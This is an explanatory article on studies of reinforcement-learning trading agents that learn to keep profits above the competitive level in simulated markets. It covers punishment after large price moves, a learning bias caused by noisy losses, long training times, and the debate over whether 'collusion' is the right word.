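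Early in training, heavy trading looked best to the agents because their opponents chose at random. When both agents then traded heavily, their profits fell, and they lowered their estimates of what heavy trading would earn. Through occasional exploration, they learned that light trading was more profitable after periods in which the price had moved only moderately. When both traded lightly, the price kept moving only moderately, which reinforced light trading.

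The agents also returned to heavy trading after a large price move, which works as a punishment. To test this, Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to trade more heavily for a single period. Its profit rose at first, but both agents traded heavily in the next period, which reduced both their profits. When agents could no longer see the last price, the extra profit disappeared. Giving them a longer history increased the extra profit even though they had more situations to learn, probably because they trained for so long.

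With heavy noise trading, prices reveal too little about a rival's orders for this to work. The agents still earned more than competitive profits because of a mistake in learning. Suppose, ignoring future profits, that heavy trading earns 10 on average and light trading 9, and that luck can add or subtract 2,000 in one period. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 that starts with an estimate of 10 for heavy trading lowers it to −10 after one unlucky period. It then switches to light trading, so it rarely corrects the error. If a lucky period instead raises the estimate to 30, the agent keeps trading heavily and the estimate drifts back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both agents end up trading too cautiously.

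| | Little noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why agents trade less | Heavy trading brings punishment | They undervalue heavy trading |
| Response when a rival trades heavily | Both trade heavily | None |
| Use of the last price | Essential | Almost none |
| Effect of more noise | Lower extra profits | Higher extra profits |

Noisy bad results mislead teams of independent learners, as in the climbing game. In the market, the same kind of error keeps rivals from competing, which raises their joint profit.

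The speculators' profits come from other traders. With little noise trading, each speculator earned about 54 and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Profits were 10% above the competitive level, so only about 5 of each speculator's 54 came from trading less, and the rest came from knowing more. With heavy noise trading, those investors lost 88 and the noise trader lost 20. These gains and losses add up to zero, so we can't tell from total profit whether the market became less efficient. Dou and colleagues looked at prices instead, and found that when profits were further above the competitive level, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger and orders moved prices more.

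### Training time and incomplete learning

The trading agents took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second, that is between 231 days and nearly 1,600 years, so agents could hardly learn this behaviour in a live market. Dou and colleagues respond that firms train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them. One of their experiments, with 1,000 separate runs, took up to six hours on 400 processor cores. Simulation removes the problem of time, but the two agents in each run learned against each other. Algorithms from different firms would have trained with different partners and might not recognise each other's punishments.

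A second objection is that high profits may only show that the agents have not finished learning. The mechanism under heavy noise trading is open to this objection, because each agent would do better if it corrected its estimates. Dou and colleagues accept that this mechanism may not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it, but argue that it is just as robust and affects the market in much the same way. The amount of information agents use each round also matters. Compte cites work by Asker and colleagues in which competitive prices were more likely when agents also calculated what the prices they had not tried would have earned.

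The effect of exploration differs across these studies. The agents in Calvano and Dou explored less over time and kept profits up by responding to past prices. Compte's sellers kept exploring, which sometimes let them leave the low price but also disrupted high prices. A firm that keeps its algorithm exploring in a changing market could therefore see less coordination than the trading simulations suggest. More competitors also make coordination harder. In the market with little noise trading, the extra profits shrank as the number of speculators grew from four to nine.

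Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement, and the trading agents had neither an agreement nor an intention to do wrong. This matters legally, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. It does not change the measured effect on prices, which was about as large when agents punished each other as when they had learned badly.
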